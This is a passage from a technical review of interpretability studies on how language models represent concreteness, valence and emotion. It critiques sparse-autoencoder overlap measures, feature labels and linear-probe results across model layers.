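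Low overlap could also arise without any categories. CharlesL appears to have pooled the features from all ten prompts on each side. If every prompt activated ten features that all prompts share and nine that belong only to its own topic, ten prompts would activate 100 features, and any two groups of ten would have an overlap of 10/190 = 0.05, even if both groups came from the same category. Shuffling the 20 prompts between the two groups many times would show how often the overlap is as low as 0.102 by chance. The positive–negative and animate–inanimate comparisons are only a partial substitute for this test, because they used different prompts, which may have had more wording in common.

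The two sides shared fewer features at deeper layers. They shared nearly half at layer 5, were mostly separate by layer 9, and overlapped even less at layers 12 and 15. But CharlesL read the activation at the last token, which was *is* in every prompt. That token starts with the same vector each time, so the overlap must be complete until attention brings in information about the topic. Some of the drop in overlap therefore comes from topic information reaching the last token, and would occur with any two sets of topics.

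### The same nouns in other text

After a reader's suggestion, CharlesL tested whether the result depended on the prompts. He put the same 20 words or phrases into five frames, then used them alone, and finally took about 280 sentences containing them from Wikipedia:

| Text | Overlap at layer 15 |
|---|---|
| Original frames, different for each category | 0.059 |
| Four neutral frames, such as "Tell me about limestone" | 0.17–0.24 |
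| Average of all five frames | 0.169 |
| Words alone | 0.154 |
| Wikipedia sentences | 0.325 |

The original frames gave 0.059 this time instead of 0.102, a difference CharlesL doesn't explain. The average of 0.169 includes the original frames, and the neutral frames alone average about 0.20. The category-specific wording therefore accounted for a good part of the separation, as CharlesL acknowledges.

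The result for words alone shows that the frames are not the whole explanation. But the features that separated the categories for words alone were mostly different from those that did so in full prompts. How strongly a feature favoured one category for words alone had a correlation of only 0.211 with how strongly it favoured that category in full prompts, so one accounts for about 4% of the variation in the other. CharlesL infers that the separation belongs to the category and not to a fixed set of features. However, two groups of unrelated words would produce the same pattern if the activations at a bare word and at the end of a prompt contain different information.

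The Wikipedia sentences are the hardest test. Their overlap was 0.325, higher than the 0.28 to 0.29 that CharlesL had treated as a sign of weak separation. Because 0.5 isn't a chance level for this measure, his argument that 0.325 is still well below 0.5 shows little.

The confidence interval for this estimate, 0.264 to 0.315, doesn't contain the estimate. CharlesL computed the interval by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples of the same size from the sentences, with repeats allowed. Such a sample contains on average only about 63% of the original sentences, and less varied text activates fewer different features. CharlesL suspects that this lowered the overlap. If so, the measure depends on the amount of text, and it makes little sense to compare 280 Wikipedia sentences with 20 prompts. The Wikipedia experiment also read the activation at the noun instead of the last token.

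### Fifty-seven concrete features and eighteen abstract ones

CharlesL also looked for individual features that consistently favoured one category. A feature counted as favouring a category if its average activation there was at least 50 and at least twice its average in the other category. It counted as stable if it favoured the same category in at least four of the five frames. Of the 57 stable concrete features, 33 favoured their category in all five frames, compared with 4 of the 18 stable abstract features.

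He suggests that concrete nouns activate much the same features in any context, while abstract nouns depend more on the surrounding words. This would fit the probing result that distinctions are hardest at the abstract end of the scale, but the criterion could also produce the difference. *Blood* was one of the ten concrete words, and one of the stable features was for blood. If a feature has an activation of 600 for *blood* and zero for the other 19 words, its average on the concrete side is 60, so it passes, and it will pass in every frame because *blood* is in every frame. The count may therefore mostly show that words such as *blood* and *limestone* have features of their own, while *governance* and *inequality* share theirs with many other political words. Counting only features that are active for at least half the words in a category would avoid this.

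About 30% of the stable features had no evident connection to concreteness. One was labelled as a feature for the letter *m*, which several of the concrete words happen to contain. CharlesL estimates that excluding such features leaves about 40 concrete and 12 or 13 abstract ones. All 75 stable features were active somewhere in the Wikipedia sentences, but he did not check whether they were still more active for the right category.

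The counts might also change with another autoencoder. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compares stable features, which tend to reappear when researchers repeat the training from a different random start, with unstable features, which don't. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, 38.9% of the unstable ones had descriptions containing the word "substring", compared with 11.3% of the stable ones. So spelling features, like the one for *m*, seem especially likely to depend on the training run.

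The study used ten items per category, one model and one size of autoencoder, and it included no causal test. CharlesL acknowledges most of these limits. The obvious next step would be to switch off the 57 concrete features and measure how the model's predictions about limestone change.

Brain scans provide some independent evidence that the categories are spread across several features. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used features from Gemma 2 2B to predict how eight people's brains responded to 200 spoken sentences. Among 160 points in the brain that respond more to sentences with abstract meanings, a feature for scenery helped predict weaker responses at 156, and a feature for emotions and relationships helped predict stronger responses at 144. Another feature, for people involved in events, was associated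 with weaker responses at these points but did not reliably predict the response at points that respond more to concrete sentences. So abstract and concrete meanings may not be opposite ends of a single direction. However, these features describe whole sentences and were chosen for predicting brain responses, so they may not be the ones that best separate abstract from concrete nouns.

### Features for emotions

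Another independent researcher trained a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 3 1B, using two stories for each of 12 emotions. The autoencoder had 2,304 features, with exactly 32 active for each token. The researcher reports that the features exclusive to each emotion are perfectly disjoint, with a cosine of 0 between any two emotions. This is true by definition, because a feature exclusive to joy is inactive for anger. With all the features included, the cosines between emotions were 0.95 to 0.99. With only two stories per emotion, a feature found only in the joy stories could just as well represent something else in them, such as a birthday party.

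In the same experiment, valence and arousal also appeared in the original activations, without the sparse features. The first two principal components accounted for 36.0% and 19.3% of the variation in the 12 emotions' average activations. One component separated *happy* from *sad*, and the other separated *excited* from *calm*. On a plot of the two components, all 12 emotions fell in the expected quadrant. This arrangement agrees with that of Anthropic's emotion vectors.

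The steering results are harder to interpret. The researcher added the valence direction to the activations and then measured their cosine with that same direction, which will rise almost automatically. Removing the direction should bring the cosine to zero at that point in the model, but it rose to 0.73, higher than after any push towards the pleasant end. A measurement problem seems at least as likely as the researcher's explanation, a hidden negative bias in the neutral prompt.

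Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) worked on a much larger scale in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, using existing autoencoders for Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. For each of 26 emotions, they took up to ten associated words and collected every feature active for any of them. For English, this gave 8,249 features in one layer of Gemma. That is about half of that autoencoder's features, so most of the 8,249 can't be specific to emotion.

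Wu and colleagues then used the features to predict human ratings of valence and arousal for 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words. The features in both languages' emotion sets predicted the ratings about as well as all the features together, and better than the features in neither set. Valence was easier to predict than arousal, as one would expect, since the arousal ratings are noisier. The predictions used decision trees, so the result doesn't show that the ratings are a weighted sum of the features.

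In their steering test for fear, they reduced 986 features in Gemma to 45, combined the directions of those 45, and added the result to the activations while the model wrote sentences around neutral words such as *conduct*. A separate classifier rated the sentences as more fearful when the added direction was stronger, and the scores for other emotions generally fell. This is decent evidence that the 45 features together influence the emotional tone, but it doesn't show what any one of them represents.

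### Features labelled as emotional adjectives

Neuronpedia, an online directory of sparse features, lists some that seem to match the emotive adjectives directly. A feature from layer 6 of GPT-2 is labeled "adjectives describing emotional states", and one from layer 10 of Gemma 2B, an older Gemma model, is labeled "adjectives that convey positive or negative emotions". Language models wrote both labels.

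The directory also lists the output tokens that each feature's direction promotes most. They include *indeed* and *insofar* for the GPT-2 feature, and *bandung* and *napoli* for the Gemma feature. None of these is an emotional adjective, but this is weak evidence against the labels. A feature active at an adjective helps predict the next word, and *indeed* can follow *happy*. A feature from the middle of a model can also act mostly through later layers, and the list leaves out those effects.

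The labels are also weak evidence. To write one, a language model reads a few pieces of text in which the feature is active, often those with the highest activations, and describes what they have in common. The GPT-2 feature is active for 0.255% of tokens, or about 8,000 of the 3.1 million in Neuronpedia's sample, so its label may not fit most of them. A second model described the same feature more broadly, as "emotional states and adjectives describing feelings or conditions", which could include physical adjectives such as *broken* and *frozen*.

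Kim and colleagues point out that another language model usually grades such labels, and that there is no correct answer to check them against. They distinguish labels that miss a pattern in the spelling from labels that miss a pattern in the context. Both errors could easily occur with adjectives, because word endings and surrounding words can mislead a labelling model as well as a probe. A feature that responds to the ending *-ful*, or to any adjective after *She felt*, could have mostly emotional examples and get the label "emotional adjectives".

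Even a label that names the right concept can be unreliable for individual sentences. Karne selected features that had labels about content and were active for both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. Even these features, which should be unusually dependable, were inactive for an English paraphrase of the sentence 7% to 15% of the time, depending on the layer, and for a Serbian translation 21% to 30% of the time.

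Researchers could easily test one of the adjective features directly by recording its activation for the same groups of adjectives, crossed by valence and sensory strength, that they would use to test a probe. They should also include words like *colourful* and *handful* to check whether the feature responds only to the ending *-ful*.

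## Which layers separate the categories best and worst

Linear probes usually separate word categories best in a model's middle layers and less well in its last layers. The differences are often small, though, and studies differ on whether models encode concreteness or valence in early, middle or late layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff offer the broadest comparison, using the same procedure to test concreteness, valence and sensory strength in ten models.

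### Fifty-eight properties in ten models

The 58 properties come from psychNorms, a database that combines dozens of studies of English words. They include concreteness, two sets of valence ratings, separate ratings for touch, sight, hearing, taste and smell, and ten measures of word frequency. Others are experimental measures, such as how quickly people recognise a word or read it aloud. Tikhomirova and Wulff picked words with data on as many of these properties as possible. Many of the words are fairly rare, with half ranking below about 9,200th in a frequency list of 57,214 words.

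Five of the models are encoders with 24 layers and at most 570 million parameters. The other five are decoders with 24 to 64 layers and at least 14 billion parameters. The smallest decoder is about 25 times as large as the largest encoder, so differences between the two groups may come from size rather than architecture. The models were also trained differently, and Tikhomirova and Wulff acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of training from those of architecture.

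In Tikhomirova and Wulff's ridge probes, putting the word in context, either in a fixed question or in 50 sentences, raised median selectivity by 0.112 (0.106 in raw R²) over the word alone, and all 58 properties became easier to recover. Averaging over the sentences worked best, but they consider the fixed question an alternative that needs less compute and performs almost as well.

The fixed question improves the scores even though it is the same for every word and so can't supply information about any particular one. The models must already have been able to derive a word's category from the word itself, and the question only made the category easier for a linear probe to read. A low score for isolated words is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks this information.

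Context also changed how scores varied with depth. Scores for words alone differed more between layers and peaked later. With context, large parts of a model stayed at 80–90% of the peak selectivity. Some models still had a clear best region, such as Qwen3-32B, whose scores peaked sharply in the middle layers and dropped steeply on both sides. RoBERTa Large, by contrast, did about equally well over a wide range of layers.

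### Center of mass

With flat profiles, the single best layer says little, because tiny differences decide which one it is. Tikhomirova and Wulff therefore also compute a center of mass, an average depth that gives more weight to layers with higher selectivity:

COM = Σ (ℓ/L)·Δ(ℓ) / Σ Δ(ℓ)

Here L is the number of layers, ℓ/L is the depth of layer ℓ, and Δ(ℓ) is its selectivity minus the lowest selectivity of any layer. An invented model with five layers shows how this works:

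| Layer | Depth | Selectivity | Δ | Depth × Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The last column adds up to 0.33 and the column before it to 0.50, so the center of mass is 0.33/0.50 = 0.66. That is slightly deeper than the best layer, because layers 4 and 5 separate the categories better than layers 1 and 2.

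The center of mass doesn't reflect how much the layers differ. A profile of the same shape that only ranged from 0.68 to 0.70 would also have a center of mass of 0.66. The center of mass can also fall at a layer that separates the categories poorly. If the five selectivities were 0.70, 0.60, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, it would be 0.6, the depth of the worst layer. The measure works best for profiles with a single peak.

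### Frequency first, concreteness and valence later

According to Tikhomirova and Wulff, frequency and similar properties of usage peak in early layers, while concreteness, valence and sensory properties peak in later ones. Their appendix lists the 58 properties for each extraction method, in what appears to be the order of their average center of mass. Each cell in the table gives two positions in these lists, first by selectivity and then by raw R², from 1 (earliest) to 58 (latest).

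| Property | Word alone | Fixed question | 50 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency (ten measures) | 1–15 / 1–20 | 2–16 / 2–15 | 1–17 / 1–30 |
| Concreteness | 24 / 32 | 26 / 45 | 33 / 39 |
| Touch | 36 / 25 | 39 / 35 | 43 / 40 |
| Sight | 40 / 38 | 44 / 44 | 49 / 47 |
| Hearing | 38 / 47 | 47 / 41 | 55 / 49 |
| Taste | 55 / 57 | 52 / 38 | 56 / 53 |
| Smell | 51 / 55 | 56 / 43 | 57 / 55 |
| Valence (nine-point scale) | 43 / 46 | 50 / 51 | 46 / 50 |
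| Valence (highest and lowest of a group) | 44 / 43 | 55 / 54 | 51 / 54 |

All ten frequency measures come before concreteness in all six lists, and concreteness comes before both sets of valence ratings. Concreteness also comes before all five senses when the lists are ordered by selectivity, but after all five when they are ordered by raw R² with the fixed question.

These numbers are ranks, not depths, so concreteness at 33 and valence at 46 could have centers of mass that differ by only one or two hundredths. The lists also mix nouns, verbs and adjectives. Still, valence and the senses fall in the same part of most lists, so there is no sign that a probe for emotive and physical adjectives would find one property in the early layers and the other in the late ones.

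The last property in all six lists is, surprisingly, one about concreteness: the share of people who correctly decide whether a word is concrete or abstract. This share is probably high for *table* and *justice* and low for *definition*, which is in the middle of the concreteness scale. A weighted sum that puts *table* and *justice* at opposite ends can't give both a high score, so a probe for this property needs something other than a concreteness direction. That may be why the property comes so late, although its position could also be unreliable if probes predict it poorly.

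### How far the models agree

To test whether the order is the same in different models, Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated the rank correlation between the centers of mass of every pair of models. With averaged sentences, the correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.99 between two encoders or two decoders, and from 0.23 to 0.79 between an encoder and a decoder. (The paper states that all of them exceed 0.30, but its own matrix has 0.23 for DeBERTa and Mistral and 0.24 for DeBERTa and Qwen3.)

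This agreement depends heavily on selectivity. When Tikhomirova and Wulff based the centers of mass on raw R² instead, 17 of the 45 correlations were negative. DeBERTa's order correlated negatively with those of all nine other models, most strongly with Phi-4 (−0.65). By this measure, the models' orders differ widely, which the average positions in the table don't show.

Frequency also accounts for some of the agreement. Sixteen of the 58 properties measure frequency or the variety of contexts in which a word occurs, and they cluster near the start. Tikhomirova and Wulff report that the correlations persist without these properties, but for BERT Large with the fixed question, removing them lowered the correlations with the five decoders from a range of 0.24 to 0.52 to a range of −0.09 to 0.20. The evidence that frequency becomes easiest to read before most aspects of meaning do is decent,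 but the evidence for an order among concreteness, valence and the senses is much weaker.

### Are the last layers worst?

No property in any model had its highest selectivity in the final layer. Tikhomirova and Wulff also counted how often the best layer was in the last fifth of a model, and how far scores there fell below the best layer's on average:

| Models | Best layer in the last fifth, by selectivity | By raw R² | Average drop in selectivity | Average drop in raw R² |
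|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoders | 0.86% | 0.52% | 0.070 | 0.051 |
| Encoders | 7.41% | 29.66% | 0.054 | 0.027 |

In decoders, almost none of the best layers are in the last fifth by either measure, whereas an even spread would put 20% there. The percentages match 5 and 3 cases out of 580 (58 properties × five models × the two extraction methods that use context).

In encoders, the last fifth of layers has far fewer than its share of best layers by selectivity, but more than its share by raw R² (172 of 580 cases instead of the expected 116). A layer can have the highest raw R² but not the highest selectivity only if its probe fitted less noise to the shuffled ratings than the probe at the most selective layer, because fitting less of this noise lowers selectivity.

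Raw R² is the more relevant measure for predicting the ratings of new words, so the evidence against using an encoder's late layers is weak. There is solid evidence that a decoder's late layers do worse, but the average drop of 0.051 in raw R² is only about half of what a probe gains from putting the word in context. Someone separating concrete from abstract nouns in a decoder should avoid the last layers, but give at least as much attention to the text around the word.

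Tikhomirova and Wulff suggest that the difference between the two groups may explain an older disagreement. Earlier studies mostly used encoders and found a gradual progression from surface features to meaning across the layers, while newer studies of decoders found that meaning is easiest to read in the middle layers. Both may be right about the models they tested, although the difference could again come from model size instead of architecture.

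### Word identity fades

A probe can predict ratings by recognising words, and Li and Subramani measured how far through the layers words remain recognisable. They trained linear probes to identify a word's dictionary form (*walk* for *walked*) and, separately, its grammatical form (past tense), using sentences in six languages.

In English, accuracy on dictionary forms was high in the first layers but fell with depth, most steeply in encoders and least in decoders with more than 5 billion parameters. Averaged over the models for each language, the drop was largest in Turkish, from 95% to 25%. By contrast, accuracy on grammatical forms stayed at about 90–100% in English through all layers. Selectivity for grammatical forms was 0.4 to 0.6 across models and languages.

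Li and Subramani conclude that word identity becomes "increasingly non-linear" with depth. This doesn't seem to fully explain why their linear probes lost accuracy, because their nonlinear probes also got worse with depth. The nonlinear probes were only slightly more accurate than the linear ones at most layers, and they had lower selectivity.

This doesn't rule out a nonlinear code, because the nonlinear probe was a small network that had to compress each activation into 64 numbers before choosing among a very large number of words. The linear probe could use all the numbers in the activation (4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B). A wider nonlinear probe might have kept more of its accuracy. Li and Subramani also point out that there are far more dictionary forms than grammatical ones and that rare words account for most errors, so dictionary forms may be harder to predict.

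The encoders BERT Large and DeBERTa-v3 Large appear in both studies. Encoders lose word identity fastest, yet Tikhomirova and Wulff could predict ratings from their late layers almost as well as from their best ones. If the concreteness probes had depended on recognising each word, they should have failed in those late layers. This suggests that the activations keep general properties of words after the exact word has become hard to read, though the comparison is rough because predicting one number is much easier than naming a word.

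### Early, middle or late

The next table shows how much the studies differ in what they measured. Ghosh and Jiang appear three times because their experiments point to three different ranges of layers.

| Study | Category | Token read | Surrounding text | Probe or measure | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tikhomirova and Wulff | 58 rated properties | All tokens of the word, averaged | None, a question or 50 sentences | Ridge regression at each layer | Decoders: middle; encoders: widely spread | Decoders: both ends |
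| Ghosh and Jiang | Concreteness ratings of nouns | Last token of the prompt | A sentence and a question about concreteness | Neural network at each layer | Early layers | Late layers |
| Ghosh and Jiang | Literal and figurative nouns | Last token of the prompt | The same | The same | Layer 2 to the last | Before layer 2 |
| Ghosh and Jiang | Literal and figurative nouns | Last token of the prompt | The same | One direction for all layers | Middle to last layer | Early layers |
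| Li and Subramani | Dictionary form | Last token of the word | Sentences | Linear classifier at each layer | First layers | Late layers |
| Wolfe and Caliskan | Word valence | The word | "This is …" | Cosines with 50 words | Layer 8 of 12, with two directions removed | Top layer, with none removed |
| Van der Ben and colleagues | Emotions in stories | Story tokens, averaged | Stories | First principal component | Apertus: second half; Gemma: layer 16 of 42 | Apertus: first half; Gemma: after layer 18, with Apertus's stories |
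| CharlesL | Abstract and concrete topics | Last token, always *is* | Short prompts | Overlap of sparse features | Layer 15 | Layer 5 |

The last four columns vary at least as much as the categories do, so this table can't be used to rank the categories. The choice of token matters from the start, because a word's own starting vector already contains a good deal of information about concreteness, while the last token of a prompt often has the same starting vector for every word.

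### A high score and the highest score

Some studies report the first layer where a probe does well, and others report the layer where it does best. If a probe's accuracy in five successive layers is 85%, 92%, 95%, 93% and 88%, one researcher can say that the model encodes the category from the first of these layers, and another that the middle one encodes it best. Ghosh and Jiang make the first kind of claim when they conclude that early layers encode concreteness. Researchers who report a center of mass make the second kind. When accuracy profiles are flat, as Tikhomirova and Wulff found, a property can easily be early by one criterion and late by the other.

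The difficulty of the contrast affects where a peak appears, or whether one appears at all. Take a probe whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 rating points in an early layer and 0.4 in a middle one. By the formula used earlier for two groups of words with a cutoff halfway between them, these are its accuracies:

| Distance between the groups | Early layer | Middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 99.4% | 99.99% |
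| 1 point | 80% | 89% |

The middle layer's error rate is a third lower in both rows. A researcher who compares the most concrete nouns with the most abstract ones will hardly notice this improvement and will report that concreteness is encoded from the first layers. On the finer contrast, the same relative improvement raises accuracy by nine percentage points and looks like a peak in the middle. The concreteness probes in Qwen3 and Gemma 3 separated the extremes with high accuracy from the shallow layers on, and they also peaked in the middle layers.

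### Ratings that ignore the sentence

The correlation between Ghosh and Jiang's predictions and the published ratings stayed high at every layer when the prompt contained no sentence, but with a sentence it peaked in the early layers and then gradually declined. They attribute the decline to later layers better representing what the word means in its sentence. If the sentence uses *window* figuratively, for example, a layer that represents that meaning will predict a rating below the published one, which lowers the correlation.

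The same decline could occur if word identity fades with depth. If the probes partly relied on recognising nouns from the training sentences, this would become less effective in later layers. For nouns presented without a sentence, it would work at every layer, because a repeated noun always has the same activation at a given layer. Ghosh and Jiang's two curves therefore fit both explanations. Splitting the data so that no noun appears in both the training and test sets would distinguish between them, because any decline that remained could not be due to the probes losing the ability to recall ratings.

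Averaging over many sentences avoids most of this conflict between ratings and context. Most of 50 random sentences with *window* are probably about actual windows, and a few figurative ones have little effect on the average. The averaged activation should mostly reflect the sense raters had in mind, even in layers that respond strongly to context. This may be one reason concreteness comes relatively late in Tikhomirova and Wulff's results and early in Ghosh and Jiang's.

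### Fixed directions and large numbers

Using one fixed direction for every layer can understate how well some layers separate a category, because the category's direction may change with depth. A probe trained separately at each layer can follow that change. For example, suppose literal and figurative uses are 1.8 standard deviations apart along the best direction in both an early and a late layer, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. If the fixed direction matches the best one in the late layer but has a cosine of only 0.3 with the best one in the early layer, the two uses are only 0.3 × 1.8 = 0.54 standard deviations apart along it in the early layer (assuming equal variation in all directions). The AUROC there falls to 0.65, even though the early layer separates the two uses as well as the late layer does.

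This would reconcile Ghosh and Jiang's second and third rows in the table. In GPT-OSS-20B, the fixed direction starts to work earlier. Ghosh and Jiang attribute this to the model's mixture-of-experts design, in which only some parts of each layer process a given token. But this is only one model, and they didn't test the explanation.

Other measures can fail in layers where probes do well. Li and Subramani found that in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a handful of principal components accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the middle layers. The cause seems to be a few very large activation values. The largest in Qwen2.5-1.5B's middle layers was about 8,000, compared with about 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Probes could still be used to identify the grammatical form of words in these layers.

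Cosine similarity is nearly useless in such a layer, as Wolfe and Caliskan found in GPT-2's top layer. A study that used cosine similarity could therefore report that concrete and abstract words merge in the middle layers of Qwen2.5, even though a linear probe separates them well there.

This problem also affects probes, but less severely. Multiplying all the activations in a layer by 10 has the same effect on ridge regression as dividing the penalty λ by 100. Tikhomirova and Wulff chose λ from the same range, 1,000 to 10,000, for every layer. They took each layer's output after a normalisation step, which should make the scales more similar, but any remaining differences would make the penalty stronger in layers with smaller activations.

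### Why late layers are harder to read

In a decoder, the final activation at *limestone* is used only to predict the next word. No later layer reads it, and the tokens that follow can attend only to activations from earlier layers. The concreteness of *limestone* therefore doesn't need to be easily readable in the final activation, except where it helps predict what comes next. Tikhomirova and Wulff likewise suggest that final layers transform information to suit the prediction task, and they caution that a low score doesn't mean the information is gone.

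A linear probe can fail to separate concrete from abstract nouns even when a layer still holds all the information needed to tell them apart. Let c be 1 for concrete nouns and −1 for abstract ones, and let s be 1 if the noun is the subject of its sentence and −1 if it is the object. Suppose an early layer holds (c, s), so a probe can read the category from the first number. A later layer replaces that number with the product of the two, giving (cs, s). Concrete nouns are now at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and abstract ones are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both categories average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. The category can still be recovered by multiplying the two numbers, since cs × s = c.

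A low score may also have simpler explanations. Late layers may add a lot of variation related to possible next words, which would make the concreteness direction harder to estimate from 3,200 training words. Or some of the information may be gone, since a network can discard what it doesn't use.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by training linear and nonlinear probes for concreteness at the best layer and the last layer, with different numbers of training words. If accuracy drops much less between those layers for the nonlinear probe than for the linear one, the information has changed form. If the linear probe catches up with more training words, added variation was the problem. If neither happens, the last layer has probably lost some of the information, although a more powerful probe might still find it.
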